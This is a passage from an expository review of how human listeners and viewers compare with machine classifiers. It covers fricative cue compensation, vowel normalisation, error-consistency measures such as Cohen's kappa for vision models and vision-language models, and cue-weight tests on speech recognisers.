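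McMurray and Jongman read the hiss-alone results as a success for raw cues. They argue that listeners must use the raw cues because it is difficult to recognise a talker or a vowel from a hiss, and so they cannot compensate for either. This is plausible, and it fits the disappearance of the vowel effect. But McMurray and Jongman had counted a poor match across talkers against the raw-cue models of whole syllables, and the same standard should apply here. The ten-cue model matches listeners' accuracy, and roughly matches their order of difficulty for the consonants, but its accuracy does not drop for the same voices.

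### How strong is the case for compensation?

The whole-syllable result is an argument by exclusion, so it is open to the objection that a more flexible classifier could get more out of the raw cues. McMurray and Jongman trained a three-layer neural network on the 24 raw cues, and it did better than the original regression, scoring 87.5% under the best-guess rule and 83.5% under the probabilistic rule. This shrank the gap between raw cues and listeners from 6.2 points to 3.7, or about nine recordings in 240. The same network scored 90.4% and 88.5% with compensated cues, so compensation still helped, but much of the original shortfall came from the regression. A network with more training data might close the rest of the gap, especially since raw cues contain information about the context. For example, onset pitch depends mostly on who is talking, so a flexible enough classifier could use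 it to estimate roughly what kind of talker produced the syllable and adjust for that without built-in compensation.

An undiscovered raw cue could also close the gap. McMurray and Jongman doubt that one exists, because they measured so many, and report that measuring the cues on different scales changed accuracy by no more than one point. They can largely rule out help from vocabulary, because most of the syllables were not words.

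A different objection concerns what the compensated model knew. McMurray and Jongman gave it the correct talker and vowel for every recording, and its training set included other recordings of the same ten talkers. Putting the compensation formula into the score for each fricative shows what this added:

$$s_c = \Big[\,b_{c0} - \sum_k \frac{b_{ck}}{\sigma_k}\,\hat{x}_k(t,v)\Big] + \sum_k \frac{b_{ck}}{\sigma_k}\,x_k$$

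The sum on the right is an ordinary regression on raw cues. The part in brackets is a constant for each combination of talker and vowel. The compensated model is therefore equivalent to a raw-cue model that is also given the talker's identity and the following vowel, and uses them to shift its boundaries. So comparing 24 raw cues with 24 compensated cues changed the amount of information as well as its form.

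Other models could use the same knowledge differently, for example by learning a separate set of cue weights for each talker. McMurray and Jongman discuss a model of roughly this kind and object that it would have to relearn a talker's effect on a cue for every consonant. That is a reason to prefer subtraction as the more economical method, but it isn't evidence that listeners subtract. McMurray and Jongman accept that another form of compensation might do as well as theirs.

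They tested how much the model's accuracy depended on perfect knowledge of the talker and vowel. When they gave it the wrong talker and vowel for some recordings, it remained more accurate than the raw-cue model until 30 to 35% of recordings were mislabeled. When they gave it only the talker's sex and roughly where in the mouth the vowel was made, it still scored between 83.5% and 90.8%. Listeners could plausibly pick up that much from a single syllable.

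### A worse fit, until the listeners could guess

McMurray and Jongman also calculated the probability each model assigned to listeners' answers for each recording. They summed the logarithms of these probabilities to get a log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when the model fits better. The 13-cue model scored −4,740 and the model with 24 raw cues −3,823.1. The compensated model, the best on every other measure, had the worst fit of the three, at −7,142.7.

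A handful of recordings caused this. For these, the compensated model gave some of the wrong answers a probability of $10^{-50}$ or less. Whenever a listener chose such an answer, perhaps by circling the wrong letter, the log-likelihood dropped by 115 or more. The raw-cue model's probabilities were less extreme throughout, so its log-likelihood dropped less when a listener gave an unexpected answer.

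McMurray and Jongman then allowed for a small share $g$ of trials on which the listener simply guesses:

$$P_g(c) = (1-g)\,P(c) + \frac{g}{8}$$

If the guessing rate $g$ is 3%, no answer can have a probability below about 0.4%, so a single unexpected answer lowers the log-likelihood by at most 5.6. The compensated model fit the listeners' answers better than the raw-cue model once $g$ exceeded one in a million. At its best-fitting guessing rate, the compensated model had a log-likelihood of −2,397.6 (3.1% guessing), compared with −3,131.2 for the model using the 24 raw cues (2.1% guessing). For the average recording, the listeners' answers were about 21 times as probable under the compensated model as under the raw-cue model.

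Adding the term seems fair here, although doing so after a model has failed is usually suspect. People do have lapses of attention, both models received the same allowance for them, and a tiny one was enough. Still, the ranking of the models reversed because of an assumption about inattention, which is unrelated to cues.

### Changing the context and keeping the hiss

The direct test of compensation is to change a consonant's context and see whether people's answers change. Cutting off the vowel removed both fourteen cues to the fricative and the best evidence of who was talking, so the drop in accuracy from 91.2% to 76.3% could have come from either loss. A later experiment separated the two by splicing the fricative from one recorded syllable onto the vowel from another. Both syllables had originally contained the same fricative, so the two pieces always pointed to the same consonant. On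 some trials, though, the pieces came from different talkers, or the fricative came from a syllable with a different vowel. Listeners were slower and less accurate on these trials.

Listeners who used only the raw cues should have had little trouble, because every cue still favoured the right answer, whereas listeners who compensate would adjust the hiss for the wrong talker or vowel. The result therefore supports compensation, although a voice that changes mid-syllable may be distracting for other reasons.

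A change of label in a predictable direction is harder to attribute to distraction. *Contextual F0 cues can outweigh talker F0 cues in fricative perception* (2026) describes earlier findings of this kind. When a hiss is halfway between /s/ and "sh", listeners are more likely to call it /s/ in a man's voice than in a woman's. Compensation would produce this shift, because the hiss of /s/ is higher than that of "sh" and men's fricatives tend to be lower than women's, so a middling hiss is high for a man. Some experimenters got the same shift by showing listeners a picture of the talker, without changing the sound.

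*The use of auditory and visual context in speech perception* (2013) compared several kinds of context using a series of such sounds. For people with normal hearing, the talker's gender affected answers most, followed by the vowel and then the formants at the vowel's onset. The experimenters also played vocoded versions, which keep only the coarse pattern of energy across frequency bands. The hiss still strongly affected people's answers, but gender and vowel no longer had reliable effects. This lends some support to McMurray and Jongman's interpretation of their hiss-alone condition, because here too listeners seem to have stopped adjusting for context they could not easily make out.

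It is less clear what listeners compare the sound with. They might use an expectation about the talker, as McMurray and Jongman propose, or the ear might exaggerate differences between neighbouring sounds, just as a tone seems higher after a low tone. This contrast effect should persist even if the talker changes between the two sounds. An earlier study reported that it does, but *Compensation for coarticulation despite a midway speaker change* (2024) tested three groups of listeners and found clear compensation only when one talker produced both sounds. Contrast alone would not explain this. But the 2026 paper on fricatives reports that the pitch of the surrounding context can count for more than the pitch of the talker. Listeners may well use both contrast and expectations about the talker.

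### Judging models by human answers

Compensation removes variation unrelated to the consonant, so it should make most classifiers more accurate, whether or not people do anything similar. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence about listeners. This is a good reason to judge models by how well they reproduce the patterns in human performance rather than by overall accuracy, as Apfelbaum and McMurray (2015) did when they returned to the question with more elaborate classifiers in *Relative cue encoding in the context of sophisticated models of categorization*. They still concluded that processing cues relative to expectations is a crucial step before categorisation. They also argue that how cues are encoded deserves as much attention as the rule that sorts them, which many studies of categorisation treat as the whole problem.

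Research on vowels has moved in the same direction. Listeners identify vowels largely by their formants, which depend on both the vowel and the length of the talker's vocal tract. Phoneticians have proposed many formulas for removing the differences between talkers, a process called normalisation. *Evaluating normalization accounts against the dense vowel space of Central Swedish* lists earlier comparisons of these formulas. Several of those comparisons ranked the formulas by how much variation they removed within each vowel, or by how close together they brought different talkers' averages.

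By that standard, the best formula leaves the tidiest categories, even if listeners' categories are less tidy. Barreda's *Perceptual validation of vowel normalization methods for variationist research* (2021) warns that a researcher can "overnormalize" by removing differences that people still hear. Barreda and Nearey (2018) had already argued that the output of a normalisation method should be judged against human vowel perception.

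Barreda and Jaeger (2025), in *Reintroducing and testing the Probabilistic Sliding Template Model of vowel perception*, applied this standard to the popular Lobanov formula. For each formant, the formula subtracts the talker's average and divides by the talker's standard deviation. A researcher can easily calculate these figures from a balanced set of recordings, but someone who has just heard one word from a stranger cannot. Barreda and Jaeger object that popular accounts of normalisation treat such figures as known. The same objection applies to the talker averages in McMurray and Jongman's model, although their tests with mistaken talkers partly answer it.

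The sliding template model estimates the talker's characteristics from the speech itself, if necessary from a single vowel. For each possible vowel, it calculates how the talker's formants would have to be scaled. It then selects the best-supported scaling and computes the probability of every vowel. Barreda and Jaeger tested the model on recordings of 139 talkers saying 12 vowels each. Twenty listeners had labelled every recording, with the talkers in random order, and averaged 95% correct. Over 1,000 repetitions, Barreda and Jaeger trained each method on 79 of the talkers and tested it on the other 60. The sliding template predicted the listeners' answers clearly better than Lobanov's formula did.

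Even the best models leave some of the listeners' answers unexplained, either because people use cues that the models lack or because they use the same cues differently. Persson and Jaeger (2023), in *Comparing pre-linguistic normalization models against US English listeners' perception*, separated these explanations. The best normalisation models had accounted for about 90% of the explainable variance in listeners' answers to natural words. To test whether missing cues explained the other 10%, they synthesised words that differed only in the first two formants, which left their 24 listeners no other cue. Listeners agreed with one another less than they had about natural words, as expected, but the same models performed best and again accounted for about 90% of the explainable variance. Since listeners could not have used an extra cue this time, Persson and Jaeger concluded that normalisation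 leaves out some other process, which they suspect is adaptation to recently heard speech.

Models built from recordings can help with adaptation too. Tan, Xie and Jaeger (2021), in *Using Rational Models to Interpret the Results of Experiments on Accent Adaptation*, started from two experiments that disagreed. Americans who had heard a Mandarin-accented talker say words ending in /d/ later gave that talker's /d/ and /t/ better ratings. Swedes who had heard Flemish-accented Swedish showed no such improvement. Tan and colleagues measured three durations that help to distinguish final /d/ from /t/: those of the vowel, the closure and the release. They then used a model that applies Bayes' rule to these measurements:

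$$p(c \mid \text{cues}) = \frac{p(\text{cues} \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_i p(\text{cues} \mid c_i)\,p(c_i)}$$

The recordings fix every quantity on the right-hand side, so the model has no free parameters to fit to listeners' ratings. The Flemish-accented consonants appeared closer to native ones than the Mandarin-accented consonants did, which would have left the Swedes less to learn. Tan and colleagues use the case to illustrate that a model can predict a null result for a particular set of recordings. They don't claim to have found the cues their listeners used, and think people probably relied on related or additional ones.

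## Comparing errors item by item

McMurray and Jongman compared their classifiers with listeners on groups of recordings, such as all those by one talker. A finer test is whether a model and a person fail on the same individual recordings or pictures. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that they do, because different cues are wrong on different items. In the earlier two-cue example, each cue is right on 90% of items, and each observer fails wherever the cue it uses is wrong.

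### Error consistency

The obvious measure is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, but accurate observers agree often by chance. Two unrelated observers who each score 90% will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Error consistency corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}} \qquad\qquad c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

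Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of items on which the observers are both right or both wrong, $c_{exp}$ is the share expected by chance, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. Kappa is 1 if they fail on exactly the same items, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

These are the values for each 90% observer when compared with the cue-1 observer:

| Compared with the cue-1 observer | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
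|---|---|---|---|
| Another cue-1 observer | 0.91 + 0.09 = 1.00 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Two-cue observer | 0.82 + 0.18/2 = 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Cue-2 observer | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

Kappa therefore separates three observers with the same accuracy, but it depends on chance as well as cues. Two observers who both use the two-cue rule, and toss separate coins when the cues disagree, also agree on 91% of items and have a kappa of 0.5. If people use this rule, a cue-1 model, a cue-2 model and a two-cue model would each have a kappa of 0.5 with a person, the same as two people have with each other, so a model can match human consistency without using the same cues.

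Random errors can also hide a shared strategy. An observer who follows a perfect cue but guesses on one item in five scores 90%. Two such observers have a kappa of zero, because their errors are independent. A kappa between a model and people is therefore hard to interpret without the kappa between pairs of people on the same items.

### People and convolutional networks

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used kappa to compare people with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. They tested 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair".

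There were four sets of pictures. One had 1,280 cue conflicts, which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Two had 160 pictures each, of line drawings and black silhouettes, and the last contained ordinary photographs. Ten people labelled the first three sets and two people labelled the photographs. The average kappas on the cue conflicts were:

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
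| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (a network from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks' errors were very similar to one another's but had little in common with people's. The two networks with the highest kappa, 0.793, had different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on cue conflicts or line drawings, and on ordinary photographs they made less human-like errors. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

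The low kappas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because two observers with different accuracies can agree on at most $1 - |p_1 - p_2|$ of the items. On the cue conflicts, where the shape counted as the right answer, people averaged 78% and ResNet-50 scored 18%. They could agree on at most about 40% of the pictures, and chance alone predicts 32%, so their kappa could not have been much higher than 0.12, however human-like the network's errors were. The actual kappa was a little over half that. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and the 16 networks 23%, which limits kappa to about 0.08. Much of the gap in kappa therefore reflects the gap in accuracy. On the cue conflicts, the 18% score is itself evidence that ResNet-50 did not rely mainly on shape, since an observer who did would score much higher.

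### Why similar errors are not enough

Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies". Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that sort a list through different steps but return the same result, so comparing results cannot show which one a computer used. Likewise, if two cues lead to the same answer on every test item, including the items where both are wrong, comparing errors cannot show which cue was used.

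Errors can also coincide because some items are hard whichever cue an observer uses. Suppose that 80% of the pictures in a test are clear, and both cues always give the right answer. The other 20% are so blurred that each cue is right only half the time, independently of the other. The cue-1 and cue-2 observers still score 90% each. They are both right on 85% of pictures and both wrong on 5%, so their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44. This is higher than the kappa between two people on the cue conflicts, even though these two observers use different cues.

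Calculating kappa separately for each level of blur would solve the problem here. Kappa would be zero for the blurred pictures and undefined for the clear ones, because nobody makes an error on those. This method doesn't help when difficulty varies from picture to picture for reasons nobody has measured, such as an odd pose or a small object.

People and classifiers do have trouble with some of the same pictures. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared 13 classifiers with human annotators on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Both the people and the classifiers were less accurate on pictures that people had taken longer to label or had disagreed about. The classifiers also had difficulties that people largely did not share. As a classifier's confidence in its answer fell, so did its accuracy, but people's accuracy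 on the same pictures fell only about a tenth as steeply.

### Larger training sets and transformers

In a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested whether newer models made more human-like errors. It compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and pictures with added noise. Some of the models were vision transformers, which can combine information from anywhere in a picture instead of relying on local filters. Others had trained on up to 940 million pictures, compared with about a million in ImageNet. CLIP, a transformer that also had a large training set, had learned from pictures paired with text.

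The human averages in this table come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark.

| Observer | Training pictures | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 72% | 0.43 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
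| ViT-L (a transformer) | 1 million | 71% | 0.222 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |

CLIP and ViT-L are the clearest cases of human-level accuracy without human-level consistency. Their accuracy was within about a point of the human average, so overall accuracy can't explain their lower kappas. Noisy Student was the most accurate model, but its errors were less like people's than those of the much weaker ResNet-50.

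The averages combine sets with different results. On five of them (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflicts and blurred pictures), more accurate models also made errors that were more like people's, and some models trained on large datasets came close to human consistency on sketches. On the other 12, which included the rotated and noisy pictures, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like.

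In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that networks make the same errors as one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training pictures. If so, the training data should matter more than the design. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet, and their kappas were between 0.56 and 0.74 on five sets of pictures. The researchers then compared ResNet-50 with another ResNet-50 trained on pictures whose textures had been replaced by those of paintings. The kappas were lower on all five sets, dropping to 0.09 on stylised pictures and 0.10 on line drawings, but only to 0.67 on silhouettes.

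Changing the texture information in the training data changed which pictures the network got wrong, which supports the idea that shared cues cause the shared errors. But the retrained network may also have been more accurate on some of these sets, and a difference in accuracy limits the values kappa can take. The test also doesn't identify the shortcuts.

### How precise is kappa?

Many of these comparisons reported kappa without any measure of its uncertainty. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) supplied one by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew a new sample of items from the original test, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa each time. They then used the range containing the middle 95% of these values as the measure of uncertainty.

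They also give kappa a more concrete meaning. Imagine that a model copies a person's result (right or wrong) on a share $q$ of items and is right or wrong independently on the rest. Then

$$\kappa = q \times \frac{2p_1(1-p_1)}{1-c_{exp}}$$

where $p_1$ is the person's accuracy. If the model and the person are equally accurate, the fraction is 1 and kappa is simply the share of copied results. If the person scores 90% and the model 60%, the fraction is about 0.43, so copying 30% of the results gives a kappa of only 0.13. The fraction is also 1 whenever the person is right on exactly half the items, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend tests on which people are right about as often as they are wrong, if the aim is to compare models that differ in accuracy.

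The two-cue observer has a kappa of 0.5 with the cue-1 observer, as if it had copied half of the cue-1 observer's results, but it never sees those results.

In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. That width is roughly the difference between human-human and human-model consistency in the 2021 study, which used 160 to 640 pictures per condition. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer as a rule of thumb. For practical purposes, they recommend accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

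High accuracy is a problem because it leaves few errors to compare. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is zero however accurate the other is. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible average kappa with people on the 2021 benchmark is 0.674, for a model that is right on 67% of the pictures. The limit falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that improves far beyond human accuracy will therefore look less human-like by this measure, even if it still uses all the cues people use.

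Klein and colleagues applied their method to the 2021 data and still found the main result, that people were more consistent with one another than any model was with people. The ranking of the models was less certain. Every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours, so a difference like the one between ViT-L (0.222) and ResNet-50 (0.208) is probably too small to interpret. The resampled rankings still mostly agreed with the original, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (Kendall's tau), which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order.

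They found more uncertainty in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. A version of CLIP had the highest error consistency, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. They estimated these intervals from simulated answers because Brain-Score doesn't store each model's answer to each picture.

### Which wrong answer?

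Kappa depends only on whether each answer was right. Suppose a person and a network label 100 pictures of cars and both mislabel the same ten, which the person calls trucks and the network calls dogs. Their kappa is 1, although they probably saw very different things in those pictures. A confusion matrix, which counts how often an observer gave each wrong label, would show the difference.

But a confusion matrix pools all the pictures of a class. If the person labels ten cars as trucks and the network does the same with ten other cars, their matrices are identical, but their kappa is slightly negative (−0.11). Each method misses a difference that the other detects, so it is best to keep every observer's actual answer to every item.

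Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, showed that the choice can reverse a conclusion. They compared vision transformers and a ResNet with people on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. By kappa, the transformers were more like people. Tuli and colleagues then turned each confusion matrix into the shares of errors that fell into each of 240 types, such as "car labelled as truck" (16 correct categories times 15 wrong answers). They measured how far apart two sets of shares, $p$ and $q$, were with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

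$$JS(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}} \qquad\qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The distance is zero when the shares are identical. By this measure, the ResNet was closer to people than the transformers were. When Tuli and colleagues ignored which wrong label was given and compared how errors were spread over the 16 correct categories, the transformers were closer again. The reversal therefore came from which wrong labels the models gave.

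They also found that after further training on altered pictures, the ResNet relied more on shape, as people do, but its kappa with people fell. Error consistency depends on everything that makes an observer fail, so it can't replace measuring reliance on a particular cue.

Liu and colleagues also looked at which wrong labels people and classifiers gave. They trained the classifiers on human labels, mistakes included. The classifiers scored between 84.5% and 90%, compared with 82% to 83% for the annotators. When two classifiers were both wrong about a picture, they tended to give the same wrong label, and did so more often than a classifier and a person did. Even classifiers that learned from different annotators' labels or had different network designs resembled one another more than they resembled people. However, pairs of annotators didn't match especially well either, perhaps because some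 of their mistakes were careless ones that no model could be expected to reproduce.

Averaging kappa across pairs of people also loses information. In the earlier example of a group split between cue 1 and cue 2, kappa is 1 for pairs who follow the same cue and 0 for pairs who follow different cues. The average is about 0.5, the same as in a group where everyone uses the two-cue rule, so only the kappas of individual pairs distinguish the two groups.

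### Vision-language models

Newer models that learn from both pictures and text have narrowed the gap with people, but most have not closed it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made a harder set of distorted pictures for models trained on web data, and found kappas between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45.

Wolff and colleagues found that part of the gap on the 2021 benchmark came from fine detail that was available to the models but probably invisible to people. They blurred each picture before giving it to OpenCLIP, a publicly available relative of CLIP. Blurring raised the model's kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people, and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. A filter they tuned to raise kappa reached 0.38, but they tested it on the same pictures they had used to tune it.

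Matching human accuracy raises the limit on kappa, but this can't fully explain the result, because kappa would have fallen if the blur had added errors at random. The extra errors must have been largely on pictures that people also got wrong. Wolff and colleagues point out that the blur roughly matches the loss of detail in human vision when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. The test fits Firestone's recommendation to give a machine human-like limits before comparing it with people. It also suggests that the unblurred model had been using fine detail as a cue.

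A few of the latest models have reached human consistency on one small test. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had already labelled. Thirty of the models can answer questions about a picture in words, and 23 of those are commercial systems whose internal workings are not public. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the kappa between people, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The other 30 of the more accurate models had a median kappa that was 78% of the kappa between people. Accuracy was a poor guide to consistency, since the two measures ranked 37% of pairs of models in opposite orders.

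The results for individual models are uncertain because the test used only 80 pictures, well below the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend. Athreya and Malladi describe the best result as parity with people but say that such agreement does not imply human-like internal mechanisms. The test also used only silhouettes, which remove texture and internal detail, so a model could match people on them and still rely on texture when a photograph provides it.

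Models that generate text can also give different answers to the same question, which limits how consistent they can be with people or other models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) measured this on a task in which models had to follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. Across three runs on the same 300 pictures, a model's kappa with itself ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. Random guesses would almost never match because there are so many possible sequences, so these failures were largely systematic.

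## Testing speech recognisers with altered sounds

Comparing errors can show that a model and a person fail on different items, but it doesn't identify the cues behind the failures. McMurray and Jongman could list every cue their fricative classifiers received. A speech recogniser, which turns recorded speech into text, receives the whole recording and learns to use whatever in it helps, so researchers have to edit the sound and infer the cues from the recogniser's answers.

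### Do recognisers match listeners?

For a long time, speech recognisers did not match human accuracy. Meyer (2013) cites comparisons in which recognisers sometimes made ten times as many errors as people. On single speech sounds, where knowledge of words can't help, they made about 2.5 times as many.

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared native speakers of British English with two newer systems, Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper. The sentences had pub noise or steady noise with the same spectrum as speech in the background, and some were spoken through a cotton face mask. According to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the largest version of Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it equalled them. Wav2vec 2.0 and the default Whisper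 did worse than the listeners.

Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, tested Whisper on sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. They measured the speech reception threshold, the ratio of speech to noise at which a listener gets half the words right. On unpredictable sentences in US English, the largest model performed like a person with mild hearing loss. Its threshold was 4.9 decibels worse in German, so the speech had to be about three times as powerful relative to the noise. In rooms with echoes, the gap between the model and people was at least 5.9 decibels. Yet Hoffner and colleagues estimate from the German penalty that the same model could beat people with normal hearing on US English without echoes.

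These results are compatible, because human-level accuracy depends on which people and items are tested. Spontaneous conversation is still hard for speech recognisers. Wepner's *When does it harm to be incomplete* cites error rates of 19.6% for a Whisper model on one collection of American conversations, about 23% for Austrian German and 45% for Hungarian. The paper also mentions a system that got 25% of words wrong but was still described as having human-like accuracy, because its task was to recognise single words cut out of German conversations.

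Listeners and models made different kinds of errors in Patman and Chodroff's study. UZH News reports that listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions, and Whisper tended to complete the sentence with words that were wrong but grammatical. Whisper's score on sentences therefore reflects what it has learned about English as well as what it extracts from the sound. Studies of acoustic cues usually avoid this by using syllables, or pairs of words that differ in one sound. Whisper's score may also reflect memorised transcripts if a test uses public recordings, as a later section explains.

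### Measuring cue weights

The basic tool, which predates the recognisers, is the continuum, a series of sounds that changes evenly from one syllable to another. Despite the even change, listeners typically switch from one label to the other within a few steps. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes how Liberman and colleagues made a synthetic continuum from /ba/ to /da/ in 1957 by changing the movement of one formant in equal steps. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017) describes a continuum from /ba/ to /pa/ that Lisker and Abramson used a decade later, which varied only in voice onset time (VOT).

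A single continuum shows whether a cue can change the answer. Comparing two cues requires crossing two continua. For "beer" and "pier", the procedure would be:

1. Edit a recording to have each of five VOTs, and combine each VOT with five onset pitches. This gives 25 sounds, some of which are cue conflicts.
2. Play every sound many times, in random order, to listeners who must answer "beer" or "pier".
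3. Give the same files to the recogniser. It can normally write any word, so restrict it to the same two answers, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them.
4. Put both cues on a common scale, such as steps along the continuum.
5. Fit the logistic regression from the first section to each observer's answers separately, and compare the weights $b_V$ and $b_F$.

The size of the weights also depends on how erratic an observer is. A tired person gives less predictable answers, which lowers both weights without necessarily changing how much one cue counts relative to the other. A cue's share of the total, $|b_V|/(|b_V|+|b_F|)$, is therefore a better basis for comparison. A recogniser that always gives the same answer to the same file can be too consistent. If a clean boundary separates all its "beer" answers from its "pier" answers, the regression has no finite best weights.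 Using recordings from many talkers usually adds enough variation to prevent this.

In an invented example, the five steps of each cue are numbered from −2 to 2, with higher numbers favouring "pier". The log-odds of "pier" are $1.5V + 0.5F$ for a listener and $0.5V + 1.5F$ for a recogniser, so the listener relies more on $V$ and the recogniser more on $F$.

| VOT | Pitch | Listener answers "pier" | Recogniser answers "pier" |
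|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 2% | 2% |
| −2 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | −2 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 98% |

The recogniser and the listener are equally accurate on the clear syllables in the first and last rows. With 20 answers to each of the 25 sounds, even the smaller weight of 0.5 would be about five standard errors from zero, so both cues would be highly significant for both of them. A paper could truthfully report that they use the same two cues, even though VOT has 75% of the total weight for the listener and 25% for the recogniser. The two usually disagree when the cues conflict strongly.

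The regression also assumes that each cue has the same effect whatever the value of the other, so it would misdescribe the Korean speakers in Yu's account who answered "voiceless" only when VOT and pitch both indicated it. Adding a term for the product of the cues, $b_{VF}VF$, would help detect such a rule.

### The trouble with artificial speech

To synthesise a continuum, a researcher must first guess which cues to include. Li, Trevino and colleagues (2012) object in *A psychoacoustic method for studying the necessary and sufficient perceptual cues* that if this guess is inaccurate, listeners may use different cues than they would for natural speech.

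Li and colleagues' method, developed in Jont Allen's group at the University of Illinois, removes or masks parts of recorded syllables. One experiment cut off progressively more of the consonant, another filtered out high or low frequencies, and a third added white noise. The points at which listeners' accuracy fell below a threshold showed when the important part of the sound occurred, which frequencies it occupied and how much noise it could withstand. The three experiments used six recordings of each of 16 consonants and 52 listeners in total. They found that the essential part of /s/ and /z/ lay between 3.6 and 8 kilohertz, and that of "sh" and the first sound in "genre" between 1.4 and 4.2 kilohertz.

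Some recordings also contained "conflicting cue regions", energy that listeners did not need to identify the right consonant but that made them hear a different one when the main cue was removed. Removing a cue from natural speech can therefore expose a cue to another consonant, in which case the drop in accuracy reflects both the missing cue and the exposed one.

An accident in another study supports the objection about synthesis. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how the speed of a sentence affects the vowel people hear at the end of it. Slow speech well before a word makes its vowel seem shorter by contrast, while slow speech just before the word makes the vowel seem longer. When the vowels in "peel", "pill" and "full" were clear, changing the speed had almost no effect on native speakers of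 English. But "fool" was badly synthesised, and they identified it correctly only 32% of the time. Changing the speed raised their accuracy on that word to 66%. In a further test, native speakers also used speed when "peel" and "pill" were distorted and covered by crowd noise.

An experimenter who had tested only the faulty "fool" would have concluded that native speakers rely heavily on timing. The same problem could arise with recognisers, and may be worse, because they learn mostly from real recordings and their response to an edited sound may depend on a click or an unnatural join that people ignore. Cutting and filtering natural speech avoids guesses about cues but also produces sounds unlike ordinary speech. The evidence for a cue is stronger if it seems to matter in both edited and untouched recordings than if it has been tested in only one kind.

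### The same cues with different weights

Reid, Gnevsheva and Suominen (2022), in *A comparison of machine learning algorithms and human listeners*, ran a test of this kind on 14 people and two recognisers. They edited stop consonants, which talkers make by blocking the air and then releasing it. Some edits changed cues to whether a stop was present: the burst of noise at its release, the silence before the burst and the onset of the vowel. Others changed cues to voicing, which separates /b/ from /p/: voice onset time (VOT), the loudness of the puff of breath and the vowel onset. People and recognisers chose from the same fixed set of answers.

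The cues affected people's answers and significantly predicted the recognisers' answers, though with different weights. Reid and colleagues conclude that recognisers may be relying on the same key acoustic information as people. This is reasonable if it means that the recognisers' answers changed with cues that people also use. It would be too strong if it meant that recognisers and people decide in the same way, because the invented example would also count as relying on the same information. The different weights are more informative because they predict which syllables people and recognisers will label differently.

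The choice of cues also favoured agreement between recognisers and people. Reid and colleagues edited properties that matter to human listeners, so they could find that a recogniser ignored one of them, but not that it used something people ignore. Finding that would require testing a wider range of properties.

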